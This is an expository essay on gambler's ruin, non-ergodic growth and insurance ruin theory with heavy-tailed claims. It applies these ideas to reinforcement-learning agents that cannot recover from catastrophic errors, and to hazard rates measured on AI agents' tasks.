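# Gambler's ruin, Kelly betting and non-ergodic growth as precedents for learning agents that must avoid catastrophe

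## Ruin, growth and learning: the basic ideas

Ruin theory is the branch of probability that studies processes that stop permanently once they reach a certain state. A gambler with no money cannot place another bet, and an insurer with no surplus cannot pay another claim. Mathematicians first studied ruin in games of chance in the seventeenth century, and later in insurance and investment. The same problem now arises for computer programs that learn by trial and error, because some trials do damage that later trials cannot repair.

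A player starts with 3 dollars and repeatedly bets 1 dollar on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, winning a dollar on heads and losing one on tails. The game favours the player, with an average gain per toss of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 dollars. With unlimited credit, the player would be up 20 dollars on average after 100 tosses. Without credit, the player must stop once the 3 dollars are gone. This happens after three tosses if all are tails, which has probability 0.4³ = 6.4%. It happens after five tosses if there are four tails and one head, with the head among the first three tosses, which adds another 4.6%. The chance of having gone broke by the seventh toss is 14.3%, and if the player keeps playing indefinitely, the standard formula for gambler's ruin gives a chance of about 30%.

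The player's money follows a random walk, a path made of successive random steps. Zero is an absorbing barrier, a boundary the walk never leaves once it touches it. Ruin in general means reaching a state from which the process cannot continue or recover; in this game, that state is zero. The reserve is the distance from the present state to ruin, initially 3 dollars. The drift is the average step, here +0.2 dollars, and positive drift moves the walk away from ruin. The ruin probability is the chance of hitting the barrier from a given starting reserve, over an infinite horizon unless a finite one is stated.

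About half of the players who are ever ruined in this game are ruined in the first seven tosses. A player who survives those tosses has usually won a few dollars, and so would need a longer run of tails to reach zero.

### Averages, products and logarithms

The 0.2 dollars per toss is an expected value, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. It is also what a large crowd of players would average on one toss. When stakes are fixed, as above, gains add up from toss to toss, and so do their expected values. In most investments, however, the gain or loss is a share of whatever the investor has at the time, so successive returns multiply.

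*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin of this second kind. A player starts with 100 and bets everything on each toss. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so the expected gain is 5% per toss. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, which matches a 5% gain on each toss, but three of the four results are below the starting 100. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

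Logarithms make such games tractable because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ are the factors by which wealth changes, then

$$\ln W_n = \ln W_0 + \ln r_1 + \ln r_2 + \dots + \ln r_n .$$

The logarithm of wealth is therefore itself a random walk with additive steps, and over a long run the average of many independent steps settles near its expected value. In this game a head adds 0.405 and a tail subtracts 0.511, so the drift is about −0.053 per toss. That number is the growth rate, the long-run average change in the logarithm of wealth per step, and it corresponds to a loss of about 5% per toss. At this rate a player takes roughly 90 tosses on average to fall from 100 to 1. The expected value after 90 tosses is about 8,000, held up by a very small number of players with extraordinary runs of heads. (A process is non-ergodic when, as here,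 the average over many copies differs from the average along one of them.)

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a bet that could lose a player's entire wealth has a growth rate of minus infinity, however good the odds are. A player who loses at most a fixed fraction of their current wealth on each bet never reaches zero, so ruin for that player has to mean falling to some floor above zero, such as the smallest stake the casino accepts. The logarithm is used here only to keep track of growth, and none of this shows that a player ought to maximize log wealth.

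### Agents that learn by trying

The gambler above knows the coin's odds, but reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, deals with agents that start without such knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which an agent interacts with an environment step by step. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

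The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and the rewards. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and the agent can see which state it is in. In the coin game, the state is the player's money, the action is the size of the bet, the reward is the gain or loss, and zero is a state the player can't leave.

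A multi-armed bandit is a simpler model in which the state never changes. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs, like a player choosing among slot machines, and no pull alters the machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the study of such problems back to 1933. The agent's goal is to pull the best machine, but it can only find out which one that is through exploration, which means taking actions of uncertain value to learn about them.

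One widely used answer is optimism. The agent adds a bonus to its estimate for each machine, larger the less often it has tried that machine, and then pulls the machine with the highest total. In the simplest version that Murphy gives, the total is

$$\hat\mu(a) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the average payoff so far, $N(a)$ the number of pulls and $c$ a constant. Suppose $c = 1$, machine A has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls, and machine B has averaged 0.5 over 4. A scores 0.7 and B scores 1.0, so the agent pulls B, and if B goes on averaging 0.5 the agent keeps at it until B has had about 25 pulls. The rule sends the agent where it knows least. With slot machines that is sensible. It is the wrong instinct where the least known action might also be the last one.

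Researchers grade such rules by regret, the gap between what a learner obtained and what a reference policy would have obtained. If B's true payoff is 0.5 and A's is 0.6, those 25 pulls of B add 2.5 to the regret. The reference policy varies between papers. Murphy uses the best policy for the true environment, and *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) similarly uses an agent that knows everything in advance. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) compare the learner with a mentor who may be imperfect. In each case, a good guarantee is that total regret grows more slowly than time, so that regret per step shrinks towards zero.

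### What the guarantees take for granted

Such a guarantee requires early mistakes to become negligible over time. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent makes 1,000 poor choices while it learns. It loses at most 1,000 in total reward, which is 0.001 per step over a million steps and less over a longer run. But suppose one of those choices, at step 500, ruins the agent, so that it earns nothing afterward while the reference policy goes on earning 1 per step. The loss over a million steps is then about 999,500. Regret per step is close to 1, and a longer run doesn't reduce it because the loss grows by 1 with every step.

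In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) explain how the theory excludes the second case. For bandits, it is enough to assume that rewards, or at least their expected values, are bounded. Any single pull then has a finite expected loss, which later pulls can make up. Bounded rewards are not enough for Markov decision processes, because an action can also lead into a bad state. The usual further assumption is either that someone resets the environment after each episode or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Plaut and colleagues add a less obvious device, which is to measure regret only along the states the learner has reached. By that measure, an agent trapped in a bad state still scores perfectly if it does as well as possible from there.

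The reset has a curious effect on the vocabulary. Murphy's survey has absorbing states too: an absorbing state leads only back to itself, with zero reward. But after the agent enters one, a new episode may start from a fresh initial state. Reinforcement learning has kept the gambler's barrier and put a new bankroll behind it. In a simulator or a video game this is simply accurate. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. (They call the property that every state is reachable from every other "ergodicity", a condition on states and so a different thing from the agreement of averages.)

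According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error, which lets algorithms "cheerfully try all possible behaviors". They define a catastrophe as an error that no later action can repair. Without the assumption of recovery or a substitute for it, no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

### How a small hazard adds up

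An agent that acts many times need not do anything reckless to be ruined. Let the hazard be the probability of ruin at a given step, given that it has not yet happened. If the hazard is a constant $h$, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is

$$S(n) = (1-h)^n \approx e^{-hn}.$$

If the chance of ruin at each step is 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

| Steps | Survival at a hazard of 1 in 10,000 | Survival at a hazard of 1 in 1,000,000 |
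|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90.5% |

If the hazard stays constant and above zero, ruin eventually comes with probability one. Making the hazard a hundred times smaller only makes the average time to ruin a hundred times longer. If the hazard falls quickly enough, however, there is a chance of never being ruined. For example, if it starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves after every 10,000 steps, the hazards over all future steps add up to 2, and the chance of never being ruined is about $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. The coin player's hazard also falls, from 6.4% at the third toss to 4.9% at the fifth and 3.7% at the seventh, because survivors hold larger reserves. This is why 70% of those players are never ruined.

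Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take a safe route, which earns 80 points a trip, or a direct route, which earns 90. Each trip on the direct route carries the same 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, which lowers the average to about 89 points, still better than the safe route for a single trip. Yet a robot that always takes the direct route completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, worth 8,910 points, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. Baumann and colleagues use the case to argue against short-term averages. It supports that argument but does not by itself count against expected value, because the expected total over the robot's whole working life also favours the safe route once there are 23 or more trips to make. (The direct route is also twice as fast, so counting by hours would put the crossover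 later.) The single-trip average is misleading because it applies only if the robot has survived to make the trip.

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to represent a constant hazard, which is the discount factor $\gamma$. Most algorithms multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a little below 1, and Murphy interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. A discount factor of 0.9999 therefore corresponds to our hazard of 1 in 10,000. But this hazard is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot represent the robot's risk of ruin, which depends on the route.

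It is hard to find out whether a real hazard is constant. The research organisation METR tests AI agents on software and research tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human needs. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard per minute of human time fitted the results well. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Ord gave up the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than they would under a constant hazard.

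The newer reading also has a problem, which Ord noted in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks carry a hazard of 1% per step and half carry 0.1%. The average hazard is 0.55% at the start. After 200 steps, most of the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks and the average is down to 0.23%, although no task's hazard has changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this sorting cannot be distinguished from a real decline using curves of success against task length, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at some length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if every task has a 50% chance of success, but half the time if the agent always solves half the tasks and never the others. Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that hazards fall within a task. For the five most capable models in the earlier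 of two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard, under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

Failing a METR task is not ruin, because someone can restart the agent. Zhao's measurements depended on such restarts. An agent facing a real absorbing barrier gets only one run, and surviving 10,000 steps of that run is weak evidence of safety, because an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster at each step would survive that long more than a third of the time.

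Gamblers and insurers have never been able to restart after ruin, and the theories developed for them can be used to work out how large a reserve to hold and how much of it to stake. In most of these theories, the odds are known. A learning agent has to discover the odds by acting, and the actions it learns from may ruin it. How much of this earlier work can a learning agent use if it cannot restart?

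## Gambler's ruin: the chance of losing a fixed reserve

The oldest of these theories began with a dice problem that Blaise Pascal sent to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. Two players compete over repeated throws of three dice. The first player wins a throw that totals 11, and the second wins a throw that totals 14. The winner of a throw removes one of the opponent's points if the opponent has any, and otherwise gains a point. The first to reach 12 points wins the game. Equivalently, each player starts with 12 coins and hands one to the opponent after each lost throw, until one player has none left.

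Pascal doubted that Fermat could solve it. Pierre de Carcavi, who passed letters between the mathematicians, reported the outcome to Christiaan Huygens that September, in a letter that Richard Pulskamp translated for *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance* (2009). Fermat had found that the player with the 11 could safely bet 1,156 against 1 on winning, but not 1,157. Huygens replied two weeks later with a general rule. Three dice make 11 in 27 ways and 14 in 15 ways, so the odds on any one point are 9 to 5. For a match of 12 points, one raises both numbers to the twelfth power, which gives about 1,156.8 to 1, so a player favored by less than two to one on each point is nearly certain to win the match.

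Huygens published the problem in 1657 as the last of five exercises. Jacob Bernoulli later restated it for players with any number of coins and any odds, according to *Methods and Conversations in (Post)Modern Thermodynamics* (2023).

### From one bet to the whole game

Suppose a player wins one unit with probability $p$ and loses one with probability $q = 1-p$, and stops at zero or at a target of $N$ units. Let $R_i$ be the ruin probability from a reserve of $i$ units. After one bet the player holds either $i+1$ or $i-1$ units and faces the same game again, so

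$$R_i = p\,R_{i+1} + q\,R_{i-1}, \qquad R_0 = 1, \quad R_N = 0 .$$

Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, solves this by writing the left side as $pR_i + qR_i$ and rearranging:

$$R_{i+1} - R_i = \frac{q}{p}\,(R_i - R_{i-1}).$$

Each extra unit of reserve therefore changes the ruin probability by $q/p$ times as much as the unit before it. The changes form a geometric series, and together they must bring the probability from 1 at zero down to 0 at the target. Adding them up gives

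$$R_i = \frac{(q/p)^i - (q/p)^N}{1 - (q/p)^N} \quad (p \neq q), \qquad R_i = 1 - \frac{i}{N} \quad (p = q).$$

A player with no target, or with an infinitely rich opponent, corresponds to letting $N$ grow without limit. If $p$ is greater than $q$, the term $(q/p)^N$ vanishes and the ruin probability is

$$R_i = \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{i}.$$

If $p \le q$, ruin is certain. If $p > q$, the exponent is $i$ because the player must fall by one unit $i$ times to lose $i$ units, and each fall has the same probability, $q/p$, of ever happening.

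With $p = 0.51$, the ratio $q/p$ is about 0.961. The ruin probability is 67% for a player with 10 units and 1.8% for a player with 100. Small errors in $p$ change these results substantially. If the true chance of winning is 0.505, the player with 100 units has a ruin probability of 13.5%, and if it is 0.50, ruin is certain. Someone who has to estimate $p$ from experience would need thousands of bets to tell these cases apart.

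A player in a fair game with no target is certain to be ruined eventually, but this can take a very long time. Norton gives the average length of a fair game as $i(N-i)$ bets, where $i$ is the starting reserve and $N$ is the target. A player trying to turn 50 units into 100 would therefore make 2,500 bets on average. With no target, the average is infinite.

In a fair game the player's average wealth can't change, so the chance of reaching $N$ from $i$ is $i/N$ whatever the pattern of stakes. The chance of turning 1 dollar into 1,000 is 1 in 1,000. Borrowing removes this limit. Kuszmaul (2026), in *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined*, finds that a gambler who makes only fair bets with a leverage ratio of 10 has about a 50% chance of multiplying the money by 1,000 without going bankrupt. With leverage $L$, the chance of multiplying it by $m$ is roughly $m^{-1/L}$. Because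 the bets are still fair, the lenders must bear the losses that balance these gains.

### Stakes and reserves

Only the number of stakes in the reserve matters, not the number of dollars. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, makes the point by comparing two players. One has 20 dollars and bets 2 at a time, the other has 10 dollars and bets 1 at a time. If they bet on the same tosses, the first player always has exactly twice as much as the second, and they go broke on the same toss. With a reserve of $n$ dollars and a stake of $s$ dollars, the ruin probability for a player with an edge is therefore

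$$\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{n/s},$$

and halving the stake has the same effect as doubling the reserve. The table applies this to a player with 100 dollars and a 51% chance of winning each bet.

| Stake | Reserve in stakes | Ruin with no target | Ruin before reaching 200 dollars | Average number of bets before reaching 200 dollars or zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 10 | 67% | 40% | 99 |
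| 5 dollars | 20 | 45% | 31% | 380 |
| 2 dollars | 50 | 14% | 12% | 1,904 |
| 1 dollar | 100 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 4,820 |
| 50 cents | 200 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 9,993 |

If the casino accepts arbitrarily small bets, a player with an edge can bring the ruin probability as close to zero as they like by betting less each time. But smaller bets make the game longer, and the 50-cent player needs about a hundred times as many bets as the 10-dollar player.

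### Why permanent survival is possible

As with the 60% coin, the chance of ruin shrinks because the reserve grows while the stake stays the same. The player with 100 dollars and 1-dollar bets has a 1.8% chance of ruin before reaching 200 dollars. The chance of ruin before the next doubling is 0.03% from 200 dollars and about 1 in 9 million from 400. Each chance is roughly the square of the one before, so the total chance of ruin over infinitely many doublings is still 1.8%, which matches the formula. In a fair game, the player has a 50% chance of ruin before each doubling, so the chance of getting through $k$ doublings is $1/2^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows.

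The hazard rises before it falls. A player with 100 dollars who bets 1 dollar at a time cannot go broke in the first 99 bets. Whelan (2025), in *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk*, notes that the average total gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the spread of outcomes grows only with its square root. The average gain eventually outgrows the spread, but this can take many bets. For a player who starts with 100 units and gains an average of 0.01 per bet, Whelan calculates that the chance of being at least 100 units down, if the player could keep betting while in debt, rises until the 10,000th bet and then declines.

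This protection depends on the stake not growing along with the reserve. Suppose a player with 100 dollars stakes 10 until the money has doubled, then 20 until it has doubled again, and so on, without lowering the stake after losses. Every doubling now fails 40% of the time. Only 7.7% of such players get through five doublings, and all of them eventually go broke, although every bet was in their favour. A player who stays with 10-dollar bets has a 33% chance of surviving for ever. (Staking a fixed fraction of current wealth, which means betting less after a loss, works differently and belongs with the Kelly criterion.)

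A growing reserve also gives no protection against an event that takes all of it at once. *Gambler's Ruin with Catastrophes and Windfalls* (Hunter, Krinik and colleagues, 2008) adds such events to the model, along with windfalls that take the player straight to the target. If the player with 1-dollar bets also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything at every toss, the chance of reaching 200 dollars falls from 98% to about 63%. With no target, ruin is certain, because the chance of losing everything at each toss never drops below 1 in 10,000, however rich the player becomes. The delivery robot on the direct route faced the same kind of risk, since the parcels it had already delivered did not protect it from the crowd.

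### Timid play and bold play

When the odds are against the player, the advice about stakes reverses. In American roulette, a bet on red pays even money and wins on 18 of the 38 numbers. Norton considers a player with 50 units who wants 100. The player fails 99.49% of the time when betting one unit at a time, but 52.63% of the time when staking all 50 at once. A larger reserve barely improves a small bettor's chance of reaching the target. Meyer (2013) shows that the chance of ever getting 100 dollars ahead with 1-dollar bets is below 1 in 37,648, no matter how much money the player brings. Each extra dollar only prolongs play by about 19 bets.

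Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the theory in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. As Shepp (2009) retells their story, the mafia will kill a debtor who does not repay a fixed sum, and the only source of money is a casino. The debtor should use bold play, staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage proved that no other strategy gives a better chance when the odds are unfavourable. With bold play, a debtor who has 25 dollars and owes 100 must win twice in a row, which happens 22.4% of the time at roulette. The chance is 0.03% with 1-dollar bets, and would be 25% in a fair game.

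The reason is that every dollar staked on red loses 1/19 of a dollar on average. The average final wealth, which is the target multiplied by the chance of reaching it, must therefore equal

$$\text{starting money} - \tfrac{1}{19} \times \text{average total staked}.$$

The bold debtor stakes 25 dollars and, if that bet wins, 50 more, for an average total of 49 dollars. The debtor who makes 1-dollar bets stakes an average of 474 dollars before the game ends, and the casino takes its share of the whole amount. A player with an edge gains on average from each dollar staked, so the aim is to stake as much in total as possible before the game stops. Small bets do this by making the game last longer. In the table above, the player with 10-dollar bets stakes an average total of 987 dollars, and the player with 1-dollar bets stakes 4,820.

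Always betting the minimum is called timid play. Siegrist proves that it gives the best chance of reaching a target when the odds are favourable and there is a minimum bet. *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Dubins, 1998) shows that timid play remains optimal if the chance of winning varies with the player's wealth, provided it never falls below one half.

If the casino limits the size of bets, bold play, which means always staking as much as the limit and the target allow, can be slightly worse than staking a little less, because a loss may leave the player just short of a sum from which a few wins would reach the target. Schweinsberg (2004) proved in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that this happens whenever the limit is an irrational fraction of the target. More basically, bold play suits only people who must play and for whom anything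 short of the target is worthless. Whelan advises avoiding unfavourable bets.

A player who does not know the odds cannot tell which of the two strategies to use. But Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that come close to the best possible chance of success whatever the odds are. This is possible because their gambler may stake any amount, however small, and so can risk almost nothing to learn about the odds before making a serious bet. A learning agent can do the same only if it can make the risk of each trial equally small.

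### Rare large wins

So far a win has been as large as a loss. Whelan instead lets a win pay $K$ units while a loss still costs one, and lowers the chance of winning to keep the average gain at 1% of the stake. The investor starts with 100 units, stakes one each time, and stops after tripling the money or losing it all. The last column of the table gives the solution to the same recurrence without the target.

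| A win pays | Chance of winning a bet | Ruin before tripling | Average final wealth (multiple of the start) | Ruin with no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50.5% | 13% | 2.6 | 13.5% |
| 2 units | 33.7% | 34% | 2.0 | 37% |
| 20 units | 4.8% | 64% | 1.1 | about 90% |

All three bets have the same expected value and stake but very different ruin probabilities. Large wins are rare, and the investor can run out of money while waiting for one. When a win pays 20 units, about one investor in twelve loses the first 50 bets and so loses half the reserve.

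If the investor instead loses 1% of the stake on average, larger payoffs make ruin less likely. The chance of ruin before tripling is 98% when a win pays one unit but 71% when it pays 20, because a lucky win may end the game before the small losses add up. In a fair game, the chance would be about 67%. With 20-to-1 payoffs, then, a small edge or disadvantage makes little difference to the chance of ruin.

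Large payoffs also bring ruin sooner. Whelan finds that a fair game starting at 100 units with a target of 400 lasts 30,000 bets on average when a win pays one unit, and 934 when it pays 99.

One approximation covers both the size of the stake and the size of the payoff. For a small edge and no target,

$$\text{ruin probability} \approx \exp\left(-\frac{2 \times \text{drift} \times \text{reserve}}{\text{variance}}\right),$$

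where the variance is the average squared deviation of a single result from its mean. With a stake of one unit it is roughly $K$, so raising the payoff from 1 to 20 divides the exponent by about 20. Doubling the stake doubles the drift but quadruples the variance, which halves the exponent. An investor with 20-to-1 payoffs would therefore have to cut the stake to about a twentieth of a unit to get back to a ruin probability of 13.5%. The approximation works only if each single loss is small compared with the reserve. A gambler can make sure of that by choosing the stake, but an insurer has to pay claims of random size.

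## Insurance ruin theory and heavy-tailed losses

The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced a model of an insurer's reserve in 1903, before mathematicians had a general theory of random processes, and Harald Cramér developed it in the 1930s. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, premiums come in steadily and claims arrive at random. The insurer's surplus at time $t$ is

$$U_t = u + ct - \sum_{i=1}^{N_t} X_i ,$$

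where $u$ is the starting reserve, $c$ the premium income per unit of time, $N_t$ the number of claims so far and $X_i$ the size of the $i$-th claim. Claims arrive independently at an average rate $\lambda$, and their sizes are independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$. Ruin occurs when the surplus first falls below zero.

Expected claims are $\lambda\mu$ per unit of time. The insurer charges premiums at the rate $c = (1+\theta)\lambda\mu$, where the safety loading $\theta$ is the proportion added to expected claims. If $\theta$ is zero or negative, ruin is certain, as it is for a gambler without an edge.

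The surplus can fall only when a claim arrives. Between claims the insurer earns $(1+\theta)\mu$ on average, and it pays $\mu$ per claim on average, so the surplus after each claim follows a random walk with a drift of $\theta\mu$ per claim. Each claim lowers the surplus by its full size, whereas the gambler lost one unit at a time. In the examples below, the average claim is 1 and $\theta$ is 0.2, so the insurer gains 0.2 per claim on average, and a reserve of 50 would cover 50 average claims without any premium income.

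### The adjustment coefficient

For the gambler with unit bets, each extra unit of reserve multiplied the ruin probability by $q/p$. Lundberg found a similar constant for claims of varying size. The adjustment coefficient $R$ is the positive solution of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{RX}\right] = 1 + (1+\theta)\mu R ,$$

and Lundberg's inequality states that the ruin probability $\psi(u)$ satisfies

$$\psi(u) \le e^{-Ru} .$$

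*Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* (Pham, 2008) describes an approach to the proof that goes back to Hans Gerber. It uses the quantity $e^{-RU_t}$, which is close to zero when the surplus $U_t$ is large and greater than 1 when the surplus is negative. Premiums lower this quantity and claims raise it. $R$ is the value at which the two effects cancel on average, so the expected value stays at its starting level of $e^{-Ru}$, even if the process stops at ruin. The stopped quantity is above 1 in every history that ends in ruin and never negative in the others, so its expected value, $e^{-Ru}$, is at least $\psi(u)$. The same argument applied to the gambler gives $R = \ln(p/q)$ and an exact formula, because the gambler lands on zero without overshooting.

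Suppose claims follow an exponential distribution, so that the chance of a claim above $x$ is $e^{-x}$. The equation then gives $R = \theta/(1+\theta)$, which is 1/6 in our example. Chen (2024), in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*, gives the exact ruin probability:

$$\psi(u) = \frac{1}{1+\theta}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\theta u}{1+\theta}\right).$$

With a reserve of 50, the probability of ruin is about 0.0002, and with a reserve of 100 it is about 0.00000005. Every additional 14 units of reserve makes ruin ten times less likely. The arrival rate $\lambda$ does not appear in the formula, because an insurer with twice as many customers goes through the same random walk twice as fast.

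Pham's derivation of $R$ also gives the most likely path to ruin. With exponential claims and a 20% loading, claims in histories that end in ruin typically arrive about 20% more often than usual and are about 20% larger. At that pace, a reserve of 50 lasts about 250 claims. Ruin takes a long run of moderately bad luck, so an insurer watching its accounts would usually see the reserve shrinking well before it runs out.

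### Heavy-tailed claims

All of this requires $\mathbb{E}[e^{RX}]$ to be finite for some positive $R$. Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, define a heavy-tailed distribution as one for which this expectation is infinite for every positive $R$. The adjustment coefficient then does not exist, and Lundberg's inequality gives no bound on the probability of ruin. Such distributions are common in insurance. For example, insurers use the lognormal to model car claims, according to *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021).

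For example, if claims follow a Pareto distribution in which the chance of a claim above $x$ is $(1+x)^{-2}$, the average claim is again 1. The probability of a claim above 20 is then 1 in 441, compared with 1 in 485 million for exponential claims with the same average.

Most heavy-tailed distributions in practical use are subexponential, which means that for any fixed number $n$ of claims,

$$\frac{P(X_1 + \dots + X_n > x)}{P(X_1 > x)} \to n \qquad \text{as } x \to \infty .$$

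For large $x$, the chance that at least one of the $n$ claims exceeds $x$ is also about $n$ times the chance that a given one does. So a very large total is almost always due to a single very large claim. For instance, if two of the Pareto claims add up to more than 20, there is a 90% chance that one of them exceeds 20 by itself. For two exponential claims the chance is under 10%, and a total that large usually comes from two fairly large claims.

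For subexponential claims and a large reserve, the ruin probability is approximately

$$\psi(u) \approx \frac{1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu}\int_u^\infty P(X > x)\,dx .$$

The integral divided by $\mu$ is the integrated tail of the claim distribution. (Strictly, the integrated tail is what has to be subexponential, and *A new class of large claim size distributions* (2013) notes that the approximation holds exactly when it is.)

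Zachary (2014), in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem*, proves the result in a way that shows why it holds. With an average claim of 1, the surplus after $n$ claims is usually close to $u + \theta n$, and the next claim causes ruin if it is larger than that. Summing $P(X > u + \theta n)$ over all $n$ gives roughly the integral above divided by $\theta$. The harder part of the proof is showing that all other ways to be ruined become negligible as the reserve grows, which probabilists call the principle of one big jump.

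For our Pareto claims the integrated tail is $1/(1+u)$, so the approximation is $5/(1+u)$.

| Reserve | Exponential claims, exact | Pareto claims, asymptotic formula | Pareto claims, numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.00000005 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.000000000000003 | 0.025 | 0.031 |

The asymptotic formula is an approximation, and here it underestimates the probability of ruin, which is the dangerous direction. The error is worse with a smaller loading. Peralta, Rojas-Nandayapa and colleagues (2017) use these same Pareto claims with a loading of about 5% as a test case in *Approximation of Ruin Probabilities via Erlangized Scale Mixtures*. For a reserve of 100, the exact ruin probability is 0.325, while the formula gives 0.188. Even for a reserve of 1,000, the exact value is 0.025 and the formula gives 0.019.

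Reserves are much less effective against Pareto claims, whichever column one uses. To reduce the ruin probability to 1%, an insurer with exponential claims needs a reserve of 27, and one with Pareto claims needs about 550. To reach 0.1%, the first insurer must add 14 units and the second about 4,500. Higher premiums also help less against Pareto claims. With a reserve of 50, raising the loading from 20% to 40% makes ruin about 450 times less likely if claims are exponential, but only about half as likely if they are Pareto.

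Heavy-tailed claims also change how ruin typically happens. By the same approximation, half of the insurers ruined by Pareto claims from a starting reserve of 50 had built it up to more than 100 when the fatal claim arrived. Nothing in their accounts would have warned them. Half of the ruined insurers are left with more than 51 in unpaid claims, which is more than they started with.

### Many small claims at once

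An insurer can face heavy-tailed losses even if no customer makes a large claim, because one hailstorm may damage thousands of cars. Klinge and Schmeck model this by letting the insurer's clock occasionally jump forward, so that all the claims from the skipped time arrive together. On average, the clock runs at normal speed, so the expected total of claims, and therefore the premium, is unchanged.

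In one of Klinge and Schmeck's examples, individual claims are exponential with mean 1, as above. The clock runs steadily at 90% of normal speed and makes up the remaining 10% in jumps whose lengths follow a Pareto distribution. If the tail exponent of the jumps is 2 and the loading is 20%, their asymptotic formula gives a ruin probability of $0.0125/u$. For a reserve of 100 that is about 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 21 million without the clustering. They also prove that if both the claims and the jumps are light-tailed, clustering always lowers the adjustment coefficient.

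The independence assumption in the Cramér–Lundberg model therefore matters a great deal. An insurer that examined its claims one by one would find each small and harmless, and would calculate an $R$ that did not apply to it.

*An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) applies ruin theory to PFAS, industrial chemicals that persist in the environment for a very long time. In its model, a claim can set off further claims, called by-claims, which have their own size distribution. If both kinds of claim have Pareto tails, the kind with the heavier tail determines how fast the ruin probability falls as the reserve grows, however many moderate claims the insurer also has.

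### Estimating the claim distribution

So far the insurer has known its claim distribution. In practice it has to estimate one from past claims, and the part that decides ruin is the part it has seen least of. Under the Pareto distribution above, an insurer with 1,000 past claims has a 68% chance of never having had one larger than 50. Claims of that size make up about 4% of the expected total, so leaving them out changes the estimated average only slightly. If the insurer fits an exponential distribution with the correct mean, it will put its ruin probability at a reserve of 50 at 0.0002, which is too low by a factor of about 700. (Investment strategies can produce misleading track records for the same reason.)

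*Ruin probability for the quota share model with phase-type distributed claims* (2023) shows how much the estimated ruin probability depends on the distribution fitted to real loss data. It compares the ruin probabilities from three fitted distributions with estimates obtained by resampling the observed losses. A mixture of exponential distributions seemed to overstate the ruin probability, an Erlang distribution (the distribution of a sum of several exponential variables) greatly understated it, and a mixture of Erlang distributions did best.

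However, resampling can never produce a loss larger than the largest one in the data. A distribution with a maximum always has an adjustment coefficient, provided the loading is positive, so an insurer relying only on its recorded losses will conclude that its ruin probability falls exponentially. To allow for a slower decline, it has to assume something about losses larger than any yet recorded.

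An insurer that correctly assumes a Pareto tail still needs to know the exponent. In simulations reported in *A characterization of ruin-inducing probability measures in a renewal risk model* (2026), ruin from a reserve of 250 was about 31 times as likely with a tail exponent of 3/2 as with 5/2.

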